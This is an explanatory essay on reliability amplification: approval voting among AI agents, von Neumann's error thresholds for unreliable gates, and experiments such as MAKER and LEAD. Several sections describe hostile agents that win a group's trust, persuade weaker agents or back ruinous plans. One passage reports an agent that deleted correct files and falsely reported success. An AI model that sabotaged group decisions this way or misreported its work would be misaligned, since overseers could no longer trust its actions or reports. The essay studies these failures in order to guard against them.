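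A policy counts as benign only if it is benign on every input. A distribution A is ε-close to benign if some distribution B, made up entirely of benign policies, lies within a total variation distance of ε from it. That distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that A and B give to the same event:

d(A, B) = max |A(S) − B(S)|, where S can be any set of policies.

Suppose the urn holds 1,000 equally likely policies, of which 990 are benign and 10 are hostile. The nearest benign distribution drops the 10 hostile policies and spreads their probability over the other 990. The probability of drawing a hostile policy is 1% from the urn and 0% from the benign distribution. No other event's probability differs by more, so the urn is 0.01-close to benign.

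We can also describe the urn as a mixture that produces a benign policy with probability 1 − ε and some other policy with probability ε. The definition puts no limit on how bad the other policy can be, so Christiano treats it as an adversary.

The task is to turn A into a new distribution A⁺ that is δ-close to a benign policy of similar capability, where δ is much smaller than ε. A⁺ can run any number of copies of A and use any other available resources, but it must respond to a series of observations within some time limit, such as a day. The benign policy must be of similar capability because a system that refused every request would be benign but useless.

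The only randomness in this definition is in which policy is drawn. A reader of Christiano's post objected that combining three identical agents is not useful, so the scheme must depend on independent results. Christiano agreed, and pointed to the requirement that a benign policy be benign on all inputs. Inputs that turn nearly every policy hostile are therefore a problem for security amplification instead.

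Taken literally, the requirement is stricter than necessary for voting to help. For example, thousands of models might each always fail on a different scattered 1% of invoices. None of them is benign, so the distribution is far from benign. But only about 1% of the models fail on any particular invoice, so a vote among three of them would help. Christiano's informal version covers this case because he uses a distribution and the single policy obtained by averaging it interchangeably.

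### How the vote works

A supplier bills a company for 120 chairs after delivering 100. The company could sensibly pay for 100, ask for a corrected bill, or ask for the missing 20 chairs. A hostile agent might propose paying in full and approving the supplier's future bills automatically.

The system draws three agents and lets them talk for a while. Each agent then proposes one action. They hold an approval vote, in which each agent can approve any number of the three proposals. The system picks the proposal with the most approvals, breaking ties at random.

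If all three agents are benign, any of their proposals will do. If two or three are hostile, the scheme has probably failed, but with ε = 1%, that many are hostile only about three times in 10,000. The scheme's reliability therefore depends mostly on how it handles the case of one hostile agent and two benign ones, which has probability 3ε(1 − ε)², or 2.94%.

The table gives each case's contribution to the failure probability. The last column assumes that a lone hostile agent wins one vote in ten and that two hostile agents always win.

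| Hostile agents | Probability | Failure, choosing at random | Failure, voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.03% | 0 | 0 |
| One | 2.94% | 0.98% | 0.29% |
| Two or three | 0.03% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Total | 100% | 1.00% | 0.32% |

Choosing at random among three agents' proposals doesn't improve reliability, because the chosen proposal is as likely to come from a bad agent as if only one agent had been used. Voting improves reliability only if the benign agents' proposals win more than two-thirds of the votes in which exactly one agent is bad, as the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah explained in his *Alignment Newsletter* in 2019. If each agent has a small chance ε of being bad, such votes occur with probability roughly 3ε, so the bad agent must win fewer than a third of them for the overall failure rate to fall below ε.

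Christiano hopes that benign agents can recognise one another, or at least recognise good actions, somewhat better than chance. How much better they need to be depends on how they vote. Suppose the two benign agents always approve their own and each other's proposals, while the hostile agent approves only its own. Each good proposal then gets two approvals. The hostile proposal gets one, plus one for each benign agent that mistakenly approves it. It loses if neither does, wins a third of the time in a three-way tie if one does, and wins outright if both do.

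If the hostile agent fools each benign agent independently with probability p, it wins with probability (2p + p²)/3. It wins one vote in ten, as in the table, when p is about 14%. When p is about 41%, the vote is no better than a random choice, and above that it is worse. Benign agents have to be fairly discerning because they give approval readily and the hostile agent does not.

The system can repeat the procedure by treating each trio as a single agent and holding a vote among three trios. If a lone hostile trio wins one vote in ten, the failure probability falls from 1% with one agent to 0.32% with 3, 0.10% with 9 and 0.03% with 27. If benign agents never fell for a hostile proposal, nine agents would reduce it to about one in four million. Christiano regards this as the best case, in which each round roughly squares the failure probability. He expects that with imperfect judges, each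 round will more often just divide it by some constant, which he hopes will be large.

Christiano also added the vote to the code for ALBA, an early version of iterated amplification. The agents vote just before the step that combines them into a more capable system, so each part of that system is the product of a vote. He then moved the problem from a column of issues marked "FIXME: will fail" to one marked "TODO: needs improvement".

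### Ninety-nine good answers and one bad one

In ordinary redundancy, three computers run the same calculation and the majority result stands. This works because every correct computation gives the same result, so two matching results are good evidence that the result is right.

The three benign agents dealing with the chairs may give three different answers, all of them good. Christiano illustrates the problem with an agent that picks at random among 100 answers, 99 good and one bad. If agents with good answers have no way to agree with one another, no procedure can bring the failure probability below 1%.

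More votes do not help. Out of 10,000 agents, about 100 choose the bad answer and about 100 choose each of the good ones, so the vote counts can't be used to identify the bad answer. Voting does help if an agent with the same 1% failure probability gives one particular good answer the other 99% of the time. A majority vote of three such agents fails 0.03% of the time.

So the agents have to contribute something that a tally of their first choices does not contain, and the discussion gives them a chance to do this. An agent that would have asked for a corrected bill can see that paying for 100 chairs is also fine, and that approving all future bills is not. It only has to judge another agent's proposal correctly, even if it would not have thought of it. This is plausible for many decisions, since people can often see that a plan is sound even when they couldn't have come up with it. It is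 less plausible when a plan's flaw is as hard to find as the plan itself.

Theorems about voting usually avoid this difficulty by assuming that there is one right answer. Karge and Rudolph (2022), for example, derive how many agents approval voting needs to identify the true state of affairs with a given probability, even if some voters are incompetent or malicious. Their result allows any finite number of alternatives, but only one is true. Christiano's agents, however, face many acceptable actions and must first settle on one. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* draws an answer from several models, and its guarantees similarly depend on how much the good models overlap.

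### A series of decisions

Paying for some chairs is a single decision, but a day's work involves many, and the later ones often make sense only as part of a plan that began with earlier ones.

Suppose three benign agents play one side of a game of chess, and each forms a plan before the first vote. One wants to sacrifice a bishop to break open the other king's defences, another wants to exchange queens and win slowly with an extra pawn, and the third wants to advance in the centre. All three plans are good, and the bishop sacrifice wins the vote. Only the agent that proposed it knows how the attack is supposed to continue. If that agent fails three moves later, the other two can see that their side is a bishop down, but they don't know what the sacrifice was meant to achieve.

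The group has in effect committed itself to one agent and lost the protection of the other two. If each agent has an independent 1% chance of failing on each move, a single agent has a 63% chance of failing at least once over 100 moves. If the group could instead hold a proper vote on every move, and benign agents always recognised a bad one, the group's chance of failing would be about 3%. But if the agents keep voting for moves from their own separate plans, the group may end up mixing all three, for example by sacrificing a bishop for an attack it never carries out.

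The problem is worse with an agent that was hostile from the start, as in the urn. It can propose an excellent first move, win the group's trust and wait. Suppose the group follows whichever agent wins the first vote, and a hostile agent looks just like the others at that point. A group with one hostile agent then follows it a third of the time, and the failure probability returns to about 1%.

Christiano answers with a much stronger requirement. An agent carries a private state, including its plan and the reasons for it, from one step to the next. He wants the agents to be able to build a consensus private state together that serves the same purpose as any that one of them could have built alone. In the chess game, all three would work out the attack before anyone gave up the bishop, and any two could continue it if the third failed. It would also be enough for only two agents to share the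 plan, if the third could judge between them when one later went wrong.

Each agent has to understand the plan. If the agents only have copies of it, they depend on whoever wrote it, and a hostile agent that helped write it could have put in a flaw. Some plans may also be hard to explain. A strong chess player can sense that an attack will work without being able to give the moves that justify it. A group that requires everyone to understand the plan would have to pass up that attack, so it would be more reliable than its best member but worse at chess.

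### Unequal abilities and lost time

Unlike ordinary redundancy among computers, Christiano's vote requires, roughly, that the faulty agent be no cleverer than the working ones, and he suspects that any reliability amplification scheme would. If the urn contains friendly humans and, with probability ε, a malicious superintelligence, then a group of two humans and a superintelligence will probably do what the superintelligence wants, because it can argue better than they can and the discussion gives it the chance to.

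If one hostile agent is always enough to control the group, voting makes failure more likely. One agent drawn alone is hostile with probability 1%, but a group of three contains at least one hostile agent with probability 2.97%, so voting almost triples the failure probability. With nine agents, the failure probability would be 8.6%. Adding agents makes the system safer only if each additional agent is more likely to stop a bad decision than to cause one.

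A hostile agent can also do damage by voting for a benign agent's mistaken proposal. For example, one benign agent might suggest paying for the 100 chairs, while another suggests accepting the supplier's offer of a discount in exchange for a five-year contract. Neither has noticed that a clause in the contract would ruin the company. The hostile agent has noticed the clause and approves the contract, which wins by one vote.

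Christiano argues that if the hostile agent is no smarter than the others, they can make up for this by favouring the better of the two actions, since they see the dangers about as often as it does. If it is much smarter, it will know of dangers they cannot anticipate, and they have no way to counter it. Even equal ability may not be enough, because an agent that wants to mislead can choose the topic on which the others are weakest.

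The assumption that the agents have balanced abilities is most plausible when all three are runs of the same model, because a run that has gone wrong has no more knowledge or skill than the other two. But runs of the same model are also the most likely to go wrong together. A developer who replaces two of them with different models to make their errors more independent also has to consider whether one of the three can persuade the other two.

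Voting also takes time away from the work. Ordinary redundancy only requires extra computers, because each of the three does exactly what one would have done alone. Christiano's agents must work out an answer and also argue about the options and criticise one another's choices. An agent that spends 20 minutes of an hour in discussion has 40 minutes left for its own proposal. With three nested levels of voting, each taking a third of the remaining time, it would have about 18 minutes.

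Christiano was unsure whether anything could offset this loss. Some of the discussion should improve the answer, since another agent may point out something useful, but an agent that has to defend every step will often do less ambitious work. Whether the trade is worthwhile over many rounds depends on how quickly reliability rises and ability falls.

### Where random misbehaviour would come from

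Shah doubted that the problem was well posed, though he described his own comment on Christiano's post as confused. He pointed out that voting helps only if the agent has a small probability of failure on every input. On a question where most agents fail, a vote makes failure more likely. He recognised that Christiano had assigned such questions to security amplification, but wondered what that left for reliability amplification to do.

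He concluded that it must be meant for corrigibility, which he took to be a feature of an agent's motivation rather than of its answer to a particular question. This would also explain why failures multiply when agents work together, since one agent that is no longer trying to help can corrupt the result of the whole deliberation. But he could not see how an agent would lose its corrigibility all at once and regardless of input. He would have expected a particular input to cause the loss.

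One solution Shah considered is that the agents might start with inputs too small for any of them to do harm, and the method for combining agents might keep them harmless. But then the agents would never become incorrigible, and there would be no failure probability to reduce. He also asked whether reliability amplification would still be needed if developers had perfect methods for training an agent to behave acceptably even in the worst case. It would not, because such an agent by definition never fails. If the methods were imperfect, training might make failures rare, and voting could then remove some of those that remained.

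When Shah covered security amplification in the newsletter a week later, he wrote that he had the same confusion about it and gave no opinion.

Elsewhere, Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he has an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Reliability amplification would combine many copies of him into a group that has this urge only one day in a billion. He thinks this is probably possible, because a large group is very unlikely to contain more than one copy with the urge at a time.

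If the copies' urges are independent, a group of up to 45 has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing two or more affected copies on a given day. With 1,000 copies, the chance rises to about one in two million, so the group would have to withstand more than one affected copy. Nested votes among trios could also reach the target. If a lone bad member won one vote in ten at every level, six levels would be enough, which would require 729 copies.

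The illustration makes the problem easier to picture but leaves out why an AI system would have such urges. If the cause is an unlucky choice of words during a run, three runs of one model may be enough, because the other two will probably choose differently. The cause could also be chance during training. If one training run in a hundred produces a hostile model, all three copies of that model are hostile, so a developer would have to train three models separately for a vote to help. Christiano's urn covers both possibilities, but the second is far more expensive to guard against.

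Voting also fails to catch mistakes that the agents share, even if they are sound and independent. If training has given all three the same slightly wrong idea of what the user wants, they will approve proposals that fit that idea, because none of them will see a problem. The next model learns from those decisions and may add a small error of its own, which its copies will share when they vote. Voting keeps each generation of agents close to its shared standard, but it doesn't stop that standard from drifting away from what the user originally wanted.

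## Error thresholds and the cost in capability

Christiano's plan alternates between combining calls, which makes the system more capable but less reliable, and voting, which makes it more reliable but somewhat less capable. The plan succeeds only if a full cycle leaves the system both more capable and more reliable.

### Voting on the parts or on the whole

Suppose each round combines ten calls and any one failure spoils the result, so a failure probability of ε per call becomes about 10ε for the round. Suppose also that voting works perfectly, so a group of three fails only if at least two members fail, which has a probability of about 3ε².

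With 30 calls, developers could vote on each of the ten parts and then combine the winners, or they could build the ten-call combination three times and vote once on the three results.

| Failure probability of one agent | Vote on each part, then combine | Combine, then vote on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.003% | 0.03% |
| 1% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 4% | 4.6% | 26% |

Voting on each part before combining them changes the error rate per part from ε to 3ε², and combining the parts then raises it to about 30ε². This is an improvement if ε is below 1/30. Combining the parts before voting gives an error rate of 10ε, which voting changes to 3 × (10ε)² = 300ε². This is an improvement only if ε is below 1/300.

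Voting on each part fails less often because fewer pairs of failures can do harm. Two failures matter only if they occur in the same group of three, and ten groups contain 30 such pairs. If the only vote comes at the end, a failure anywhere in one copy can combine with a failure anywhere in another, which makes 300 harmful pairs. The advantage of a final vote is that it can catch a bad plan for dividing up the task, even when every part is sound.

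If each newly trained model inherits the failure probability of the system it imitates, gains and losses in reliability compound from one cycle to the next. With votes on the parts, an agent that starts with a 1% failure probability improves to 0.3%, 0.03% and 0.0002% over three cycles, while one that starts at 4% gets steadily worse and reaches 23% after four.

### When a vote removes only part of the error

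Christiano expects real votes to fall short of this. If a lone hostile agent wins one vote in ten, each vote divides the failure probability by only about 3. After a tenfold increase in the failure probability, one vote leaves it 3.3 times as high as it was originally, two nested votes leave it 1.1 times as high, and three reduce it to 37% of its original level. Three nested votes take 27 agents for each part, so the whole combination needs 270 calls instead of ten.

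This kind of correction has no threshold, because it removes the same proportion of a small error as of a larger one. But tripling the number of calls only divides the failure probability by three, so making failure a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as many calls. If voting were perfect, nine calls would be enough to achieve that reduction for an agent that fails 1% of the time.

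### Christiano's balance condition

Christiano wrote down a condition for the gains to outweigh the losses:

Δ′ / log R′ > Δ / log R

Combining calls multiplies the failure probability by R′ and increases capability by Δ′. A vote divides the failure probability by R and reduces capability by Δ. The logarithms are there because the factors multiply. Three votes that each divide the failure probability by 3 together divide it by 27, and log 27 is three times log 3.

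The left side is the capability gained for each unit of reliability given up, and the right side is the capability lost in restoring that unit.

Suppose combining calls raises the score on a test of ability by 5 points and makes failure ten times as likely, while a vote lowers the score by 1 point and makes failure a third as likely. With logarithms to base 10, the left side is 5/1 = 5 and the right side is 1/0.477, about 2.1, so the condition holds. One combination followed by three votes raises the score by 2 points and reduces the failure probability to 37% of what it was.

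If each vote takes away 3 points instead, the right side rises to 6.3 and the condition fails. The same cycle now loses 4 points. Holding fewer votes doesn't help, because cancelling a tenfold increase takes 2.1 votes on average, which take away 6.3 points, and the combination added only 5.

Christiano thought the condition plausible but far from certain. He also required the whole procedure to use little enough compute to score a new model's answers during training, which is demanding if each score takes 270 calls. The condition treats capability as a single number and assumes that every step has the same effect. If later combinations add less than earlier ones, a system could improve for several rounds and then stop.

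### Very small errors

The balance is much more favourable if a vote reduces errors superlinearly, meaning that it removes a larger proportion of errors when errors are rarer. For example, a perfect vote divides the failure probability by 1/(3ε), which is about 33 when ε is 1% and about 333,000 when ε is one in a million. There is no obvious reason why the vote would reduce capability more in the second case.

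Suppose a vote lowers capability by 20 points, four times what one combination adds. Five combinations add 25 points, more than making up the loss, but they multiply the failure probability by 100,000. If a single vote comes first, the failure probability still falls overall when ε is below 1/300,000, because 100,000 × 3ε² is then less than ε. Christiano's general argument has the same form. The number of combinations needed to make up for a vote does not depend on ε, so they raise the failure probability by a fixed factor, and a superlinear reduction outweighs any fixed factor once ε is small enough.

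Developers may be unable to make ε that small. The process starts from a person, who is not perfectly reliable, and each new model comes from imperfect training. Christiano noted that both put a lower limit on the failure probability.

Suppose training adds half a percentage point of new failures in every cycle, and the cycle otherwise turns ε into 30ε². The failure probability then settles at about 0.6% instead of falling towards zero. If training adds a full percentage point, the failure probability climbs until the system almost always fails. It can stay low only if training adds no more than about 0.8 points per cycle.

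### Computing with unreliable parts

Limits of this kind first appeared in the theory of computer hardware. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures published in 1956, John von Neumann (1952) asked how to build a dependable machine when every part sometimes fails, including the parts that correct errors.

His parts were gates, which take in a few bits and return one. Suppose each gate returns the wrong bit with probability ε, and three independent copies of a signal, each wrong with probability η, enter a gate that returns the majority. The output is wrong with probability

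ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³),

because the gate can either pass on a wrong majority or spoil a right one.

If ε is below 1/6, repeating this correction brings any signal that is right more than half the time to a stable error rate slightly above ε. With gates that fail 1% of the time, that rate is 1.03%. The output is never more reliable than the last gate. If ε is 1/6 or more, the gates introduce errors faster than they remove them, and the signal ends up right only half the time.

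A machine also has to compute something between corrections. In von Neumann's first design, majority gates reduce errors in each of the three inputs to a computing gate, which may then add the remaining errors together. This is very close to voting on the parts and then combining them. The design works only if gates fail less than 0.73% of the time. If they fail 0.41% of the time, the final error is 2%. The design roughly triples the number of gates for each step in the longest chain of operations, so a chain of 160 steps would multiply the size of the machine by about 2 × 10⁷⁶.

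His second design, multiplexing, needs far fewer gates for long computations and doesn't depend on a single last gate. It replaces each wire with a bundle of wires. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on, and "no" if at most 7% are. After every computing stage, another set of gates pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off.

Multiplexing works if gates fail less than 1.07% of the time. If gates fail 0.5% of the time, an operation fails about 3% of the time with 1,000 wires per bundle, and about three times in ten billion with 10,000. The required bundle size grows only with the logarithm of the desired reliability. Von Neumann estimated that a machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need bundles of 14,000 wires to run for eight hours between errors, and that making the bundles 25% larger would make it 1,600 times as reliable.

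### Higher thresholds

Later researchers showed that reliable computation is possible with gates that fail much more often. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) recounts their results and proves the exact limit on the error rate for gates with two inputs.

| Gates | Must fail less often than |
|---|---|
| Three inputs, von Neumann's first design | 0.73% |
| Two inputs, von Neumann's multiplexing | 1.07% |
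| Two inputs, best possible | 8.86% |
| Three inputs, best possible | 16.7% |
| Five inputs, best possible | 23.3% |
| Nine inputs, best possible | 29.7% |

The "best possible" figures apply to formulas, which are circuits where each gate's output feeds at most one other gate. Unger conjectured that the two-input limit holds for all circuits.

For gates with three inputs, the limit rose from 0.73% to the full 1/6 mainly because later designs correct more between computing steps. In Bruce Hajek and Timothy Weller's design, described in *Reliable computation from contextual correlations* (2017), a computing stage leaves the signal barely better than a coin toss, and repeated majority votes then restore it. More correction also helps agents. If each of the ten parts gets two nested levels of voting instead of one, and the votes work perfectly, the cycle tolerates agents that fail up to about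 17% of the time instead of about 3%, but it takes 90 calls instead of 30.

Unreliable gates also make a computation slower. William Evans and Leonard Schulman proved a lower limit on the delay. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, explains this limit by tracking how much information survives each gate. If a circuit of three-input gates reliably computes a function of many inputs, its longest chain of operations must be at least 4% longer than the minimum for perfect gates when each gate fails 1% of the time, and at least 68% longer when each fails 10% of the time.

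Quantum computers also have a threshold theorem, even though an unknown quantum state can't be copied and so can't be protected by a majority vote among copies. In the late 1990s several groups, including Dorit Aharonov and Michael Ben-Or, proved that a quantum computer can instead spread each piece of information over many physical parts and repeatedly correct the errors. If every operation's error rate is below a fixed threshold, the computation can be arbitrarily long, and the overhead grows only as a power of the logarithm of its length.

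### How agents differ from gates

Von Neumann's calculations assume that every gate fails independently and at a constant rate. He called this assumption unrealistic even for hardware, since a gate's failure rate may depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings. An AI agent's failure rate can depend far more strongly on its input, and may exceed any error threshold when the agent reads an invoice with misleading small print.

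He also warned that a machine with feedback can preserve its mistakes. One of his examples is a memory device that stores a bit by firing at either every odd or every even time step. If it misfires once, it keeps the wrong bit until it misfires again. His multiplexed machine shuffles the wires in each bundle to stop errors from reinforcing one another. Distillation is also a form of feedback, but shuffling the copies of a model doesn't correct a mistake that they all share.

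Each signal in a circuit has one correct value, unlike the decisions that Christiano's agents face. This holds even when signals can take more than two values, as in *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023). A hostile agent can also choose its errors and argue for them, which a faulty gate cannot do.

Gács (1986) points out that information stored anywhere in a machine with unreliable parts decays unless the machine actively maintains it. Similarly, after a group of agents agrees on a correct plan, its members may have to keep checking that they still share it.

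### The cost of each extra nine

In a 2023 forum discussion, the computer scientist Boaz Barak argued that AI systems lack the efficient way to gain reliability that other technologies have. In those technologies, engineers can often reach a failure probability of δ with resources proportional to log(1/δ). For example, if a randomized algorithm is right two-thirds of the time, every 124 or so additional runs reduce Hoeffding's bound on the majority vote's error probability by a factor of a thousand.

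Neural networks improve much more slowly with more computation. Barak observed that using k times the computation divides the error by only about k^α, where α is less than 1. If α is one half, each thousandfold reduction in error requires a million times the computation. He added that he knew of no method that achieved logarithmic growth in computation by using more of it when the model answers, either. Christiano's weaker votes have the same problem, since the computation they require grows in proportion to 1/δ.

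Barak made the argument to question whether an AI system could deceive people without ever slipping up. Holden Karnofsky, whose post he was discussing, replied that people are also unreliable but become dependable by putting more effort into important matters, consulting one another and setting up checks, and that AI systems could do the same. Barak agreed that this would probably improve reliability but expected it to be costly. Other technologies have also needed more than repetition to become reliable. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), a post on Barak's blog, notes that commercial aviation took decades to reach its current rate of about one fatal accident in 16 million flights.

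Barak's claim is too broad if it covers every task. In two cases, repetition already needs a number of calls that grows only logarithmically as the target error rate falls. In the first, calls fail independently and are usually right. In the second, each attempt has some fixed chance of success and a program can check each answer with certainty, as with mathematical proofs. Barak described slow improvement in average error over many questions, including those that a model gets wrong on most runs. Logarithmic growth is therefore most plausible for a task that divides into small steps, each with one right answer that the model usually finds.

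## Voting on every step of a million-step task

Towers of Hanoi is a task of this kind. The puzzle has three pegs, with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. In 2025, leading models could usually write out a full solution for five or six disks, but almost never for more.

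In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk puzzle without a wrong move, using a system they call MAKER. It used gpt-4.1-mini, a small, cheap OpenAI model, and each call produced a single move. The prompt gave the rules, the previous move, the current position and a complete strategy: if the previous move didn't involve the smallest disk, move that disk one peg clockwise; otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model returned a move and the resulting position, and both went into the prompt for the next call.

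### Winning by a margin

For each move, MAKER collects answers until one of them has k more votes than any other. Suppose a vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead, and swap right and wrong throughout. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as likely, because it contains k more right votes than wrong ones. The right answer therefore wins with probability

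1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ).

If p is 0.998 and k is 3, the wrong answer wins about eight times in a billion. About 0.8% of runs through the whole puzzle would contain an error.

| Margin needed to win | Chance that every move is right |
|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | about 1 in 10⁹¹² |
| 2 | 1.5% |
| 3 | 99.2% |
| 4 | 99.998% |

A vote that ends when any answer reaches three votes is less reliable, because a wrong answer can win by three to two. It would cause about 8% of runs to fail.

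Each extra vote of margin divides the error rate by p/(1 − p), which is 499 here, so the task can be about 500 times longer at the same risk of failure. The required margin k therefore only has to grow with ln s, where s is the number of steps. The right answer's lead grows by an average of 2p − 1 votes per call, so each step takes about k/(2p − 1) calls and the total number of calls grows with s ln s. For this puzzle, that is about three calls per move and 3.2 million in total.

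Having each call make more moves makes the task much more expensive. If each move is right with probability p, a call that makes m moves gets them all right with probability pᵐ. Long answers with mistakes in different places rarely match, so most votes don't help any answer win. The cost rises in proportion to 1/pᵐ⁻¹. With the margin still at three, 1,000 moves per call would cost about seven times as much as one move per call, and 10,000 would cost about 500 million times as much.

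Even this may be too optimistic, because models can become less accurate as they go. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total by looking up and adding one number per turn. Qwen3-32B, the best model in that test, was almost always right on the first turn, but within 15 turns more than half of its runs contained an error. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Part of the cause was the earlier errors in the model's history. When the researchers planted more wrong answers in earlier turns, accuracy on later turns fell. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this weakness. MAKER avoids it by leaving the history out of the prompt.

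### Discarding suspect answers

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and sampled another. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the model tried to move a disk that lay underneath the smallest one. It found three legal moves when, under the strategy, there should have been only one, and reasoned in circles until it reached the token limit.

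Such answers were too rare to affect the average much, but they mattered because they were concentrated on certain moves. If errors had been spread evenly, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the puzzle. With a generous length limit and a program that repaired badly formatted answers, both were wrong on many more. Discarding suspect answers removed some of these extra double errors.

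Move 10,241 still needed 18 rounds of voting. The correct move took disk 2 from the third peg. In the wrong answers, the model read the list of disks from the wrong end, so it took disk 14 to be on top and placed disk 13 on it. Some of these recorded disk 13 at one end of the list and some at the other, so their votes counted separately. The correct answer won, and extra samples drawn afterwards increased its lead.

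A single unreliable step can matter more than the average accuracy over a million steps. If p were 0.6 on one move and 0.998 on all the others, voting with a margin of three would fail on that move 23% of the time. A small test can miss such a move. Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on the same 10,000 random moves, and no move went wrong both times, but that sample covered less than 1% of the puzzle.

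### What the puzzle leaves out

MAKER is strong evidence that voting can make a usually reliable model dependable over a very long task, but it does not test the harder parts of Christiano's problem. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and they acknowledge that a short program could have produced the same moves. Every step had one right answer, so exact matching was enough to count votes. It would not be enough for the company choosing among several acceptable ways to handle the bill for 120 chairs. MAKER also did not include positions written to mislead the model or agents trying to sabotage the result.

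An appendix describes a small step towards open-ended work. Multiplication problems still have one right answer, but the system has to find its own way to split them. Some agents propose splits, others vote on the proposals, and the system repeats this until the pieces are simple. As the number of votes needed to win increased, accuracy reached 100% on pairs of five-digit numbers and about 95% on pairs of six-digit numbers.

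### A shorter puzzle that defeats the vote

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports the closest thing to an outside test, which combined one move per call with a three-vote margin on another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. In this puzzle, two blocks of checkers in a row have to swap sides by sliding and jumping. The prompt again contained a winning strategy. The table gives success rates for OpenAI's o4-mini.

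| Checkers per side | Moves | One call per move | With voting | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
| 12 | 168 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 0% | 76% |

Voting helped with 11 checkers and failed completely with 13, even though the task was thousands of times shorter than the 20-disk puzzle. The model made almost no errors on most moves, but it was wrong more than half the time on a few, and there more votes only confirmed the wrong answer. It typically left out a checker when writing a long block of the same colour. This version of voting did not discard suspect answers, though Pushkin and Abbé doubt that discarding them would catch an error the model makes confidently.

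Their own method, LEAD, first takes several votes and accepts a unanimous answer. If the votes disagree, the model predicts eight moves ahead, starting both from the current position and from the one before it. The system discards predictions that contradict moves already made, then uses the rest to vote on the current move. Without the second starting point, success at 13 checkers fell from 76% to zero. A move that the model gets wrong when predicting it first can be easier when the model starts from an earlier position. LEAD resembles self-correction, which also replaces a bad input with others, but it lacks self-correction's mathematical guarantee.

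With 13 checkers, LEAD used about 7 million tokens per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for ordinary voting. With GPT-5.2 and 17 checkers per side, all 17 votes were so often for the same wrong move that the researchers raised the number of votes to 70.

### Longer and less structured work

In business tasks, errors also occur in the handover between steps. *OS-Marathon* (2026) tested agents on long, repetitive computer work and found that splitting it into subtasks was counterproductive on its own. In one run, an agent completed four subtasks, then deleted correctly uploaded receipts during the fifth and couldn't find the files to restore them. A vote on what to do next would not have restored them. The next agent started from the damaged state, misunderstood what remained to be done and reported success.

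*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes a scheme much like MAKER's for business tasks. It assumes that calls with different random seeds fail independently, which is not true when some inputs are much harder than others. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of tax decisions, notes that a wrong classification early on can bias every later step. Multiplying the accuracies of the five steps can therefore underestimate overall accuracy if errors cluster on the same hard cases, or overestimate it if the handovers between steps add errors.

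It is also unclear whether an agent's risk of failure stays constant during a long task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord tentatively suggested that it does, so an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. He withdrew the idea in 2026, after further analysis seemed to show the risk falling as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success rates at different task lengths cannot settle the question, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant risk, can produce the same curve as a risk that falls during each task.

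If the risk of failure is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task. In one release of data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI agents, Zhao found that five leading models succeeded on both shorter runs more often than on the single longer one. This could mean that the risk rises during a task, or that the time a person needs is a poor guide to difficulty. In a second release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times.

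For voting, how often runs agree matters more than why they agree. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

### Agents that check one another

In Towers of Hanoi, the votes on one move don't show whether an earlier move was right. Other tasks have parts that constrain each other. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) models such a task as many yes-or-no claims, such as whether each step of a proof is valid. An agent judges each claim or abstains, and checkers test small groups of claims.

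In their example, a proof has four steps. Steps 1 and 2 are known to be valid, but the agents judging steps 3 and 4 abstain. One checker confirms that steps 1 and 4 are valid. Another finds a fault somewhere in steps 1 to 3, which must be in step 3 because steps 1 and 2 are valid.

They predict how far this process will get using density evolution, a method from the theory of error-correcting codes. It follows the average share of unresolved messages from one round to the next. In the textbook case, each claim belongs to three checks, and each check reports whether an odd or even number of its six claims are true. A check can settle a claim only if the other five are known. If a share x of the messages reaching the checks is unresolved, a check fails to settle a claim with probability 1 − (1 − x)⁵. The claim's message to one check can draw on the other two, so it stays unresolved only if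 the agent abstained and both of those checks failed. If agents abstain with probability a, the share in the next round is

a(1 − (1 − x)⁵)².

Repeated rounds settle almost every claim when the abstention rate is below about 43%. At 45%, the process stalls with about 32% of claims unsettled. The network has a threshold, as von Neumann's gates do, but its parts fail by giving no answer.

Checkers can also return no verdict, and messages can get lost. Reducing one of these problems has a different effect from reducing another. When agents abstained 40% of the time, a 10% failure rate among checkers left 14.6% of claims unsettled, while losing 10% of messages left 33.2% unsettled.

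These predictions matched simulations of the model, not measurements of real agents. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik regard MAKER as structurally similar to their model, since both combine small subtasks with redundant checks. But their theory assumes that whenever an agent gives an answer, the answer is correct. This excludes confident mistakes and correlated failures, which were the main difficulty on move 10,241 and in Checkers Jumping.

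### Retrying until a check passes

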